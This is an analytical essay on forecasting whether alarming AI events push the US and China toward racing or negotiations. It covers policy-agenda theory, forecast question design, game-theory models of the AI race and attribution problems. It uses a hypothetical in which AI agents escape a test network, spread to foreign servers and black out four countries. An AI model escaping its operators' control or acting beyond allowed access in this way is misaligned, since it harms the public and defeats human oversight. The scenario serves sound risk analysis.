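# Predicting whether alarming AI events will push states toward racing or talks

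## What is being predicted, and why the same alarm can have opposite effects

An alarming AI event is a sudden, widely noticed event that changes what governments believe about the dangers or power of artificial intelligence. A frightened state may turn to racing, which includes anything it does to get or stay ahead of a rival, such as spending more, loosening rules for its own companies, imposing export controls, increasing secrecy, or even resorting to sabotage. It may also turn to talks, which include anything it does with a rival to limit a danger, from issuing a joint statement to signing a binding agreement. Forecasters try to predict which response will follow an event and how far it will go. These predictions matter most for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

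In an imagined case, a company is testing several hundred AI agents (programs that use software to carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents get out of their test network, spread to rented servers abroad and shut down the electricity in four countries. Engineers need six days to contain them.

One plausible result is a crash programme. A president tells the nation that only a stronger AI could have stopped the agents in time. The legislature votes emergency money, the leading laboratories come under military security, and officials tighten controls on chip exports, because their greatest fear is now that a rival will master such agents first.

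An emergency summit is just as believable. Hospitals in all four countries ran on generators, two of the four are rivals, and each government can see that the next escape might start in one of its own laboratories. Diplomats revive an old draft, and the leaders sign a promise to warn one another immediately of any future escape.

The difficulty is that people in both stories have the facts right, and the facts leave room for both conclusions. Even a very large disaster might not settle the matter by showing everyone what the real problem is. Birkland (2019), a political scientist who studies how disasters change policy, takes back part of his own earlier theory on this point in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. He now argues that large events turn into symbols, and that people give the symbol whatever meaning suits the policy they are pursuing. The paper is a conference draft that offers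 an argument and no new measurements. But it fits what Birkland (1998) reported from natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, where interest groups often worked hard afterward to widen the issue or contain it.

An alarming AI event can also increase demand for AI, because AI may be part of the remedy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists "backlash" among the things an event must produce before it leads to restraint. This means people must turn against further AI development, when they may well become keener on it. After an AI-made pandemic, governments could want more AI for vaccines and surveillance. After an AI-driven cyberattack, they could want more AI for defence, and if a hostile state launched the attack, people would probably be angry at that state rather than at the technology.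 The post advocates an immediate halt to frontier AI, and its grades for each scenario are coarse judgements, but the mechanism is plausible and gives a frightened government a respectable reason to speed up AI development.

### Words for an alarm

People who write about this use several terms that sound interchangeable and aren't.

"Alarming event" is the broadest term. The event need not cause damage; a rival's unexpectedly strong model qualifies, for example. But it must change officials' beliefs, so an event they had fully expected does not count. A harm that is alarming at first can therefore become routine when repeated. Police forces used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*.

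A "warning shot" is an event that makes an extreme future AI risk believable without itself being a global catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people more worried about the next catastrophe. The entry calls a milder event a "warning sign", and uses "fire alarm" for a warning sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, so that everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. It also acknowledges that many writers treat all three terms as synonyms.

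A sharper objection to the term appears in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a discussion on the same forum. The objection is that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, because what one person takes as a warning, another takes as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. A forecaster who asks "what will governments do after a warning shot?" has already assumed that governments took the event as a warning, which is much of what the forecaster needs to predict. So the condition in a forecast should be something that a camera or a power meter could record.

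The term "focusing event" comes from the study of public policy. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined it in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland defined it more narrowly in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition of a potential focusing event: it is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. Birkland calls his theory retrodictive, meaning that it explains events after they happen, and he looks for an event's effects over the following two years.

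The definition excludes some events that are widely called crises. DeLeo, Birkland and their co-authors conclude that COVID-19 doesn't meet it, because the pandemic wasn't sudden, didn't surprise experts and wasn't confined to one place. Much of AI's progress looks more like what they call "indicators", the statistics that show a problem building up. They add that the line between such events and indicators is blurry, because indicators that build up fast enough, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does.

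Finally, a "risk awareness moment" is a point after which some audience worries so much about extreme AI risk that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The term refers to a state of opinion, which a book or a slow accumulation of small scares could bring about. Senior officials may reach it long before the public does, or it may never happen.

The blackout shows how the terms differ. It is an alarming event and a potential focusing event on the day it happens. It is a warning shot only for people who accept that the agents acted on their own and that worse could follow. Whether it brings on a risk awareness moment depends on what happens in ministries over the next weeks. If an intelligence service secretly learns that a rival has made a breakthrough, and the news shakes its government, that is an alarming event but very likely none of the others. The public knows nothing,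 nobody has been harmed, and officials may draw a lesson about the rival's power without considering any danger in the technology. Such an event could start a race, but terms defined around warnings would exclude it.

### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention so often leads to no change in policy. He built it from interviews with people in American health and transport policy, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) gives a compact account. The theory describes three streams that develop more or less independently. The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the solutions that specialists have worked out, often years earlier and for some other purpose. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what the interest groups want and the national mood.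 Now and then a policy window opens, a short period when the politics allow someone to join a problem to a solution, and measures that were politically impossible become possible. Those who join them are called "policy entrepreneurs", and they may be officials, lobbyists, academics or anyone else willing to put years into an idea.

Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, quote the theory reduced to one testable claim, that a change of agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur pushes. This claim covers only how an issue reaches the agenda, and later scholars had to add a second round of joining, in which political leaders gather the votes through concessions and package deals. Critics have also complained, with some justice, that users of the framework tell stories about past decisions without testing anything.

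The theory does explain how the same alarm can have opposite effects, because it doesn't specify which direction policy will take. The window is as open to a draft export-control rule as to a draft agreement on warning one's neighbours, and after the blackout both drafts will have sponsors. The sponsors will also disagree about timing. Those whose proposal suits the mood will hurry, and their opponents, as Birkland describes it, will try to delay until alarm gives way to an argument about costs.

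Kingdon was describing policymaking in one country, but talks need two. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg write that governments in autocracies tend to respond to problems more selectively unless the ruler's survival is at stake, that proposals depend on whether the leader is likely to approve them, and that the leader usually dominates the politics stream. So an event that fills American television for a month might open a policy window in Washington but not in Beijing, or the reverse. A state can start racing as soon as its own window opens, while talks require windows in both capitals at about the same time. Other things being equal, this is a reason to expect the more demanding kinds of talks to be rarer than the easier kinds of racing.

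### Two ladders

"Will states race or talk?" is too vague a question to score. A usable forecast names specific actions, ordered roughly by how much each one commits a government.

| Rung | Racing (scored for each state) | Talks (scored for the pair) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rhetoric: leaders say the country must win or catch up | Statement: both governments publicly name a shared danger |
| 2 | Funding and looser rules for domestic developers | Dialogue: named officials hold scheduled meetings |
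| 3 | Export controls on chips, equipment or models | Incident channel: a working line for telling the other side about a serious AI incident |
| 4 | Emergency programme: a crash effort under state direction, perhaps in secret | Written limit: both promise in a published text not to do some particular thing |
| 5 | Sabotage of a rival's AI projects | Verified limit: a promise that each side can check |

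The rungs only give an order. Rung 4 does not count as twice rung 2, and a state can skip from speeches to export controls without spending any money. The score is the highest rung on which a government takes a new step after the event and before the deadline. The step must be new because governments announce AI measures all the time, and the United States already had chip controls before any blackout. Someone also has to estimate the base rate, which is how many such steps governments would have taken without the event.

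Racing and talks need separate ladders because states can do both at once. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, while Washington kept up its restrictions on China's access to high-end chips. A single scale from "race" to "talk" would put this case somewhere in the middle, which would describe neither the understanding nor the restrictions.

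An alarming event can also lead to neither racing nor talks. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost about $8 billion worldwide. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that it produced minimal international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism prepared. Britain did change how it handles cyber crises, but that counts as neither racing nor talks. Sometimes attention itself is the obstacle. School shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the agenda but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such a divisive issue, rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. In quiet times, the same arrangements can govern how people define an issue and who gets a say in it for years. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls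 this a "policy monopoly". A single scale from racing to talks would give a year with both a crash programme and a new hotline the same score as a year in which nothing happened.

A forecaster who uses one ladder for racing and another for talks should also state the chance of both happening, because the two separate chances don't determine it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to a new racing step at rung 3 or above and a 40 per cent chance to a new talks step at rung 3 or above. The chance of both could be as low as 10 per cent, if the two overlap as little as possible, or as high as 40 per cent, if talks never come without racing. If the two were independent, it would be 28 per cent, leaving 42 per cent for racing alone, 12 per cent for talks alone and 18 per cent for neither. Independence is a poor assumption, though, since one very alarming event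 can set off both and a bad enough race can stop talks.

### Two questions that a stranger could settle

A forecast question needs a deadline, a threshold and a named source, so that people with different views will agree on the answer. The two questions below also share a trigger, which is met when Reuters and the Associated Press have both reported that AI agents acting outside their operators' control cut off electricity to at least one million people, in two or more countries, for 24 hours or longer. The forecast period starts when the second agency publishes its report. News reports make a better trigger than an official finding, because a government that announces a finding has already begun to respond.

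> **Racing.** If the trigger occurs before 1 January 2028, will the United States bring into force, within 180 days, a new rule that tightens its controls on exporting AI chips, chipmaking equipment or AI model weights to China? The answer is "yes" if a final or interim final rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, does this and takes effect within the 180 days. Speeches, proposed rules and renewals do not count.

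> **Talks.** If the trigger occurs before 1 January 2028, will the United States and China, within 180 days, each publish a text in which both accept a new limit on building or using AI? The text must name something the governments will not do, or will not let companies do. The question resolves as "yes" if either the White House or the State Department publishes such a text, and either China's State Council or its Foreign Ministry does too.

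The talks question sets its threshold at rung 4 because a question about an incident channel would already be out of date or could soon be. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel in September 2026, so asking whether they will agree on one is pointless. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they were still establishing it as of 11 November, so a question about whether it works could be out of date before any trigger occurs.

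Wording matters more than one would like. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' September texts side by side: the American one speaks of "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI", and the next meeting is due "by" November in the first and "in" November in the second. A careless question could turn on either difference. (For the talks question, both names count.)

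Requiring a published text can exclude unwritten understandings. VOA notes that the November understanding on human control appeared in no written statement after the leaders' meeting; Bessent described it to a television channel. Under the rules above, it would settle as "no" even if both militaries act on it. The requirement still seems worth keeping, since without it one side's description of a private conversation would decide the score. The six-month deadline is also a compromise, because an export rule can meet it more easily than a negotiated limit can. It therefore makes sense to ask each question a second time with Birkland's two years.

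Three features help most in answering such questions. The first is whether officials see the event mainly as a sign of a rival's strength or as a danger to both sides. The second is attribution: what caused the event, which state, company, person or AI system is responsible, and how soon anyone can establish this. The third is readiness: the proposals, institutions, contacts and political support already in place that governments can use at once.

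## Does the event show a rival's strength or a danger to both sides?

A rival-capability event mainly shows that another state is stronger than people thought. A shared-harm event mainly shows that the technology endangers both sides, whoever builds it. A forecaster should decide early how officials will interpret the news, because they will see holding back as dangerous if they focus on a rival's strength, but may see pressing on as dangerous if they focus on the shared harm.

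An analyst can settle many cases by asking who gained from the event, whom it hurt, and whom it could hurt next. The last question usually deserves the most weight, since officials can still prevent the next harm. In the imagined blackout, no state gained much, two rivals suffered, and either could cause the next escape, so this looks like shared harm. But if all four countries that lost power belonged to one alliance, and the agents came from a company in a rival state, ministers in the injured countries would wonder whether the blackout was really an accident, even if the agents behaved the same way. They would also notice what the rival's agents can do.

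The answers that count are those of the officials who have the power to act, even if they are wrong.

The launch of Sputnik is the standard example of a rival-capability event. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, a harmless 84-kilogram metal sphere that sent out radio beeps. The Soviet Union gained prestige, but the rocket mattered more than the satellite, because Soviet engineers had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent and it could threaten American cities. President Eisenhower worried less than Congress and the press did, but within a year the United States had founded a military research agency (now called DARPA) and a civilian space agency, NASA, and had voted large sums for science education. American politicians kept warning of a "missile gap" until 1961, when it turned out that the United States was ahead. The United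 States and the Soviet Union both paused nuclear testing in late 1958, but fear of radioactive fallout had more to do with that than Sputnik did.

The Cuban Missile Crisis pushed the same two governments toward talks. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks a nuclear war that would have devastated both countries seemed possible. The crisis also showed that the two leaders could hardly reach each other in time, a danger neither side had intended. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, the "hotline", and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under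 water. On the talks ladder, these count as an incident channel and a written limit, both reached within ten months. The arms race continued alongside the talks, and the Soviet Union went on to build a much larger missile force.

Two cases can't establish a rule, and these two differ in other ways. For example, diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so they already had drafts in 1963. But a simple game theory argument gives one reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere and another to expect it to be weaker than it looks.

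### Four outcomes and a threshold

Two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race, and neither knows what the other will choose. For either of them there are four possible outcomes, and a number stands for how good each one looks to that government:

- R, if both restrain;
- T, if it races alone;
- P, if both race;
- S, if it restrains alone while the rival races.

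Call the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain q. On average, restraint is then worth qR + (1 − q)S, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Suppose also that R is greater than T and P is greater than S, so that each side would rather do whatever the other does. A little rearranging shows that restraint pays if

> q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a government loses by restraining itself when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains itself. An alarming event can change either difference. The numbers below are invented to show how.

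| What officials conclude | R | T | P | S | Restraint pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Racing endangers the country that races | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A rival's lead would be worse than we thought | 10 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0.80 |
| Anyone's racing endangers everyone | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0.50 |

At the start, a government will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. An accident that shows racing to be dangerous lowers both payoffs from racing, T and P, by 2, which cuts the threshold to one-third. News of a rival's strength instead lowers S, the payoff from holding back while the rival races, because falling behind now looks worse. This raises the threshold to 80 per cent.

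An accident that takes two points from T and P, but nothing from S, harms only the country whose laboratory caused it. Runaway AI agents would cross borders, so a country that restrains alone would still suffer from its rival's racing, and S would fall too. P − S would then return to 4, its value before the event, and all of the improvement would come from R − T. A government that gives its rival a 40 per cent chance of restraining would switch from racing to restraint if the danger fell only on those who race, but would keep racing if it fell on everyone. A shared danger therefore favours restraint, but less than a danger that falls only on those who race, because a state can't escape a shared danger by holding back on its own.

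None of this works if T is greater than R, meaning that racing alone beats mutual restraint. With P still above S, each government then does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes the usual case for racing as one: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

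A frightening enough event could turn one game into the other. If T starts at 11 and the other numbers are as in the first row, no value of q makes restraint worthwhile. If an accident then takes two points off both T and P, restraint becomes worthwhile once q exceeds 0.67. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the race in this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They find that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is greater than the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to such a model could create conditions for cooperation.

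### The claim that a warning shot changes nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a limited disaster would not by itself slow a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can), and might speed it up. Tan therefore considers it too hopeful to expect, as many people do, that such a disaster would serve as AI's "Chernobyl moment" and make states cautious.

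The model has two states, and the race ends when one of them deploys its AGI. That state is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share s. (Tan writes S for this share, but S already has a meaning here.) Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each side D. The payoffs are:

> Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
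>
> Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because the follower suffers as much from the leader's mistake as the leader does. Each state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. To find that point one sets the two payoffs equal, the catastrophe cancels out, and the prize at which a state will deploy is

> V* = I / ((1 − 2s)π)

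The damage from a catastrophe, D, no longer affects when a state deploys. If I is 10, π is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing, a state deploys once the prize reaches 20, whether D is 50 or 5,000. A state that simply weighed its own gains against its own losses would wait for a prize of 70 if D were 50, and of 120 if D were 100. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The gap widens as D increases.

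Nuclear war is different in this model. A state that waits survives as long as nobody strikes, so the damage from a war counts only against striking, and a more destructive war raises the threshold for starting one. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on 1962 as a precedent for AI.

The race speeds up if a state believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. The threshold then becomes, with s at zero,

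> V* = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose a state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 50, the smallest prize for which the state will deploy is 10 instead of 20. If a warning shot doubles D to 100, that threshold falls to zero. The more the state fears a catastrophe, the more it hurries to deploy before a rival it considers less careful.

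The algebra is right, but Tan assumes that a warning shot changes only what officials believe about D, the size of the catastrophe. An accident would surely also change their estimate of π, the chance of avoiding it, and the threshold still depends on π. If both sides lower their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the plain threshold doubles from 20 to 40. So on Tan's own equations, proof that AI is harder to control than people thought should slow the race, but proof that a failure would do more damage should not. This effect matters only when the prize is near the threshold. If officials already think AGI would be worth 1,000, raising the threshold from 20 to 40 makes little difference.

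The effect of an accident also depends on whose AI failed, even though the two cases might look much alike on television. In the earlier example, the state that trusts itself more has D at 50 and a threshold of 10. An accident in the rival's laboratory that lowers π_rival from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the threshold to zero, while an accident at home that lowers π_self from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it to 25.

Tan's result depends mostly on the assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if this state doesn't. The follower's payoff contains the same π as the leader's because somebody deploys at that moment in either case. Elsewhere in the model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so both states would be safer if both waited, but Tan doesn't include mutual waiting among the options compared. In terms of the four-outcome game, Tan sets q to zero, so R, the value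 of mutual restraint, has no effect on the result. The other strong assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. If the follower were sure to get a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the first example would double to 40, and with an equal split there would be no reason to hurry.

Tan's main evidence is that the race between the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were raising the alarm about AGI. That fits the model, but it would also fit if the alarms hadn't reached the people in charge.

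### The claim that racing is a failure of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also assume that the winner takes all, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They grant advocates of racing that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what a state would get if it won.

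A state racing alone would first have to avoid a war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The state would then have to keep control of a system that is assumed to be able to defeat any superpower's armed forces, including its own. If it managed both, a handful of people would command that system, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive this. All three dangers reduce T, the value of racing alone. Once T is below R, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

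Their illustrative payoffs are 10 if both states restrain, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice once a state's confidence that its rival will also restrain, q, exceeds only 0.11. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but that would make restraint best whatever the rival did, which their text rules out.) A state that needs only 11 per cent confidence can accept quite unreliable verification. Inspections would raise q without changing the payoffs.

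Katzke and Futerman add that the threshold falls as the payoff gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is often true, but not always, because that gap is R − P, while the threshold depends on R − T and P − S. For example, starting from the payoffs in the table's first row, if an event convinces a state that its rival's racing is two points more dangerous than it had thought, whether or not the state itself races, P falls to 2 and S to −2. Mutual racing now looks worse compared with mutual restraint, but the threshold is still 0.67.

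One of their examples shows how an accident's effect can depend on what the rival is expected to do. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds. An accident that raised the 10 per cent to 25 would reverse the decision. But if China were certain to go ahead, the United States would see holding back as certain disaster, and the same accident would not change its decision.

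Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address the rival's choice more directly. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a side gets 4 for racing alone (T), 3 if both hold back (R), 2 if both race (P) and 0 for holding back alone (S). They lower P to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and increases several risks of catastrophe. Then they lower T to 3, because the winner may not come to dominate others. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could sabotage the data centres or steal the model, since no AI company can yet keep out a determined state.

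They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, however, it is still weakly dominant, because it does just as well as restraint if the rival restrains (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). The authors warn readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers, only on their order, but the order is what makes racing weakly dominant.

Their better argument is that a government's own choice affects the chance that its rival holds back. Racing persuades the rival that it must race too, while a government that holds back can still offer cooperation or threaten to sabotage a runaway project. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of holding back whatever the government does, then on their final numbers restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. If racing would cut that chance to 30 per cent, racing is worth only 1.6, while restraint is still worth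 2.4. This argument against racing therefore works only if the rival watches what the government does and responds to it.

The writers all accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Tan, like Katzke and Futerman, believes the winner could dominate everyone else. They disagree about whether the rival will race regardless of what the other state does, so a forecaster first needs to know what officials believe about this. If officials believe the rival will race regardless, Tan's model is the better guide, and a shared-harm event may do little more than frighten them. If they think the rival's choice depends partly on theirs, the trust dilemma fits better, and the same event could make talks possible. The next most useful thing to know is whether officials think their own laboratories are safer than the rival's, since this belief can turn fear of a catastrophe into a reason to hurry. It also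 matters whether they believe they would lose everything by coming second.

Officials often reveal these beliefs. "China will build it anyway" is a statement about q, and "better us than them" is close to the belief that speeds up the race in Tan's model.

The trust dilemma seems to describe the present better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and skilled people still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed that coming second meant ruin. But these authors have a case to make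 against racing, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Tan's model would also become more realistic if one side learned that the other was close to deploying something decisive, because little time would remain to influence the other's choice.

### Events that show power and danger at once

Many AI alarms will be mixed events, which show both power and danger, because the same ability often produces both. Agents that can shut down a power grid are a weapon if somebody controls them and a danger to everyone if nobody does. Washington saw the strong, cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 mostly as news about a rival, whereas Claude Mythos, an American model with strong hacking skills, was mixed from the start.

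In the game, a mixed event changes several payoffs at once. Suppose a government learns from it that anyone's racing endangers everyone, as in the last row of the table, and also that the rival is stronger than it had thought. T falls to 6 and P to 2 as before, but S now falls by six points, two for the shared danger and four for the rival's strength. These changes cancel out, so the threshold stays at 0.67. It would be 0.50 if officials considered only the danger, and 0.80 if they considered only the rival's strength. The same event could therefore lead a government that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of restraining to hold back on the first reading and race on the second.

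Several things affect which reading officials choose. They can check whether the ability works on command, because a system that does remarkable things only after it has escaped is not yet of much use to its owner. They can also check whether their own laboratories have the same fault. A government that finds it at home will have trouble treating it as a foreign problem. Some officials may not take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. If an event shows both strength and danger, an official who discounts the danger will see only the rival's strength.

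Lobbying also matters. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the talk of a race with China to the American technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. An AI company whose product had just caused a disaster would have an obvious motive to shift attention to China.

Even officials who accept the danger may take it as a reason to speed up. Rendall and colleagues discuss the best-known version of this argument, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He held that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country only just ahead could not. They reply that this takes for granted that China would not start a war to stop the project, and that Washington, once ahead, would really use its lead for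 safety. Whether or not they are right, a frightened government can use Aschenbrenner's argument to acknowledge the danger and race anyway, so a forecaster shouldn't treat an official's alarm about runaway AI as a sign that talks are coming.

Officials may also change their reading of an event over time. The Cuban Missile Crisis was a mixed event that began with a discovery about a rival's strength, and Washington responded with a blockade. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Officials learned about the common danger later, by living through the two weeks that followed. A forecaster facing a mixed event might therefore predict how officials will read it both in the first week and six months later, since the early reading could lead to export controls and the later one to an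 agreement.

The forecaster should also judge this separately for each government. After an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory, American officials might see mainly a fault that their engineers can fix, while Chinese officials see what American agents can do to a power grid. Or Chinese officials might propose talks about a common danger, while American officials suspect a trick to slow the United States down.

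## Can blame be assigned, and how soon?

Officials who suspect a trick or an attack can go on suspecting it for years if nobody can prove them wrong. Whether they will get proof, and when, is the problem of attribution. It is easier to judge as four separate questions:

1. Was AI the cause?
2. Which system was it?
3. Who ran the system?
4. Did they mean it to happen?

In the imagined blackout, engineers might know within hours that remote commands had opened the circuit breakers, but still need weeks to show that AI agents sent them. Until then, ministers will probably respond as they would to any cyberattack, so forecasts of new AI measures should stay near the base rate. Confirmation that AI was the cause raises the chances of both racing and talks, unless it comes after the policy window has closed.

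The answer to the second question depends on whose laboratory built the system. Officials become more likely to tighten export controls if a rival's laboratory built it and, as in Tan's model, should become slower to deploy if their own did. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives both governments a reason to worry about third parties, although the country that didn't publish it will be tempted to blame the one that did.

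The builder and the operator may also be different people. Suppose a criminal gang in a third country ran an American model on rented servers. If investigators get no further than "an American model", Beijing will blame Washington. If they get as far as the gang, the two governments have a common enemy, and an agreement to share information looks more plausible. If the trail leads to a rival's army, sanctions and racing become much likelier. (Players in a RAND exercise likewise chose their responses according to whom they suspected.)

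Intent is the hardest thing to establish with AI agents, because an agent can pursue an aim that no person gave it. The forecast depends on whether officials believe that the operator wanted the result. An operator's claim that its agents acted without orders may be true, but an attacker would also make that claim.

Clear answers to all four questions will be uncommon. If investigators have a 70 per cent chance of answering each question within a month, given that they have answered the one before it, they have a 24 per cent chance of answering all four.

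### When clear blame helps talks, and when it doesn't

Clear evidence of an accident gives governments a reason to make joint rules. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormal radiation from a reactor that had exploded two days earlier at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow admitted to an accident only under pressure from Sweden. But the fallout pointed to a Soviet reactor, and nobody seriously thought that the Soviet Union had poisoned its own citizens on purpose. By the end of September, governments from both sides of the Cold War had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Clear blame was not the only reason they could do this, since they also had an international agency ready to draft the texts.

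Clear evidence of a hostile act makes retaliation more likely, because the injured government becomes less confident that its rival will hold back and voters expect someone to be punished. Even then the effect may not last, so the reaction in the first month can be a poor guide to the next few years. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. President Reagan called it a massacre. Yet in 1984 the member states of the UN's civil aviation body adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, and within about three years American, Soviet and Japanese air traffic controllers had direct links with one another.

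KAL 007 also shows that knowing who did something doesn't establish whether they meant to do it. Five years later an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, killing 290 people. In both cases it was soon clear who had fired. Moscow said it had taken the Korean airliner for a spy plane, and the American crew took the Iranian one for a fighter. The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* quotes a comparison by the political scientist Robert Entman, who found that American coverage of KAL 007 stressed the guilt of the nation responsible. The *New York Times* called the Iranian disaster an accident and suggested that Iran might share the blame. So a forecaster should expect a government, at least at first, to call its own laboratory's failure an accident and a rival's failure an attack.

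Weak evidence does little to bring the two sides together. Suppose American officials are 60 per cent sure that a blackout was a Chinese attack, while officials in Beijing, who know most of what their own agencies do, put the chance at 10 per cent. Investigators then find evidence that is twice as likely after an accident as after an attack. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, each side should halve its odds of an attack. The Americans go from 60 to 43 per cent and the Chinese from 10 to 5, which leaves them 38 points apart. Evidence fifty times as likely after an accident would instead bring the Americans down to 3 per cent and the Chinese below 1.

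This assumes that both sides trust the evidence. If a Chinese company supplied the logs, and American officials thought it would supply equally reassuring ones after an attack, the 60 per cent wouldn't change.

### COVID-19, a cause still in dispute

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has lasted for years. The first known cases appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, many of them among people with links to a market that sold live wild animals. This suggested that the virus had passed to humans from an animal. But Wuhan also has a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses, and an infected researcher could have started the outbreak. To decide between these explanations, investigators need early patient records, animal samples and laboratory files, nearly all of which are in China.

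A joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in 2021 that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely" to have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. But the WHO's head said the question needed more study, and the United States and 13 other governments complained about the team's access to data. American intelligence agencies disagreed in 2021, when four leaned towards natural infection with low confidence and one towards a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The CIA favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided. There was much less dispute about intent, since the American agencies had agreed by 2021 that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

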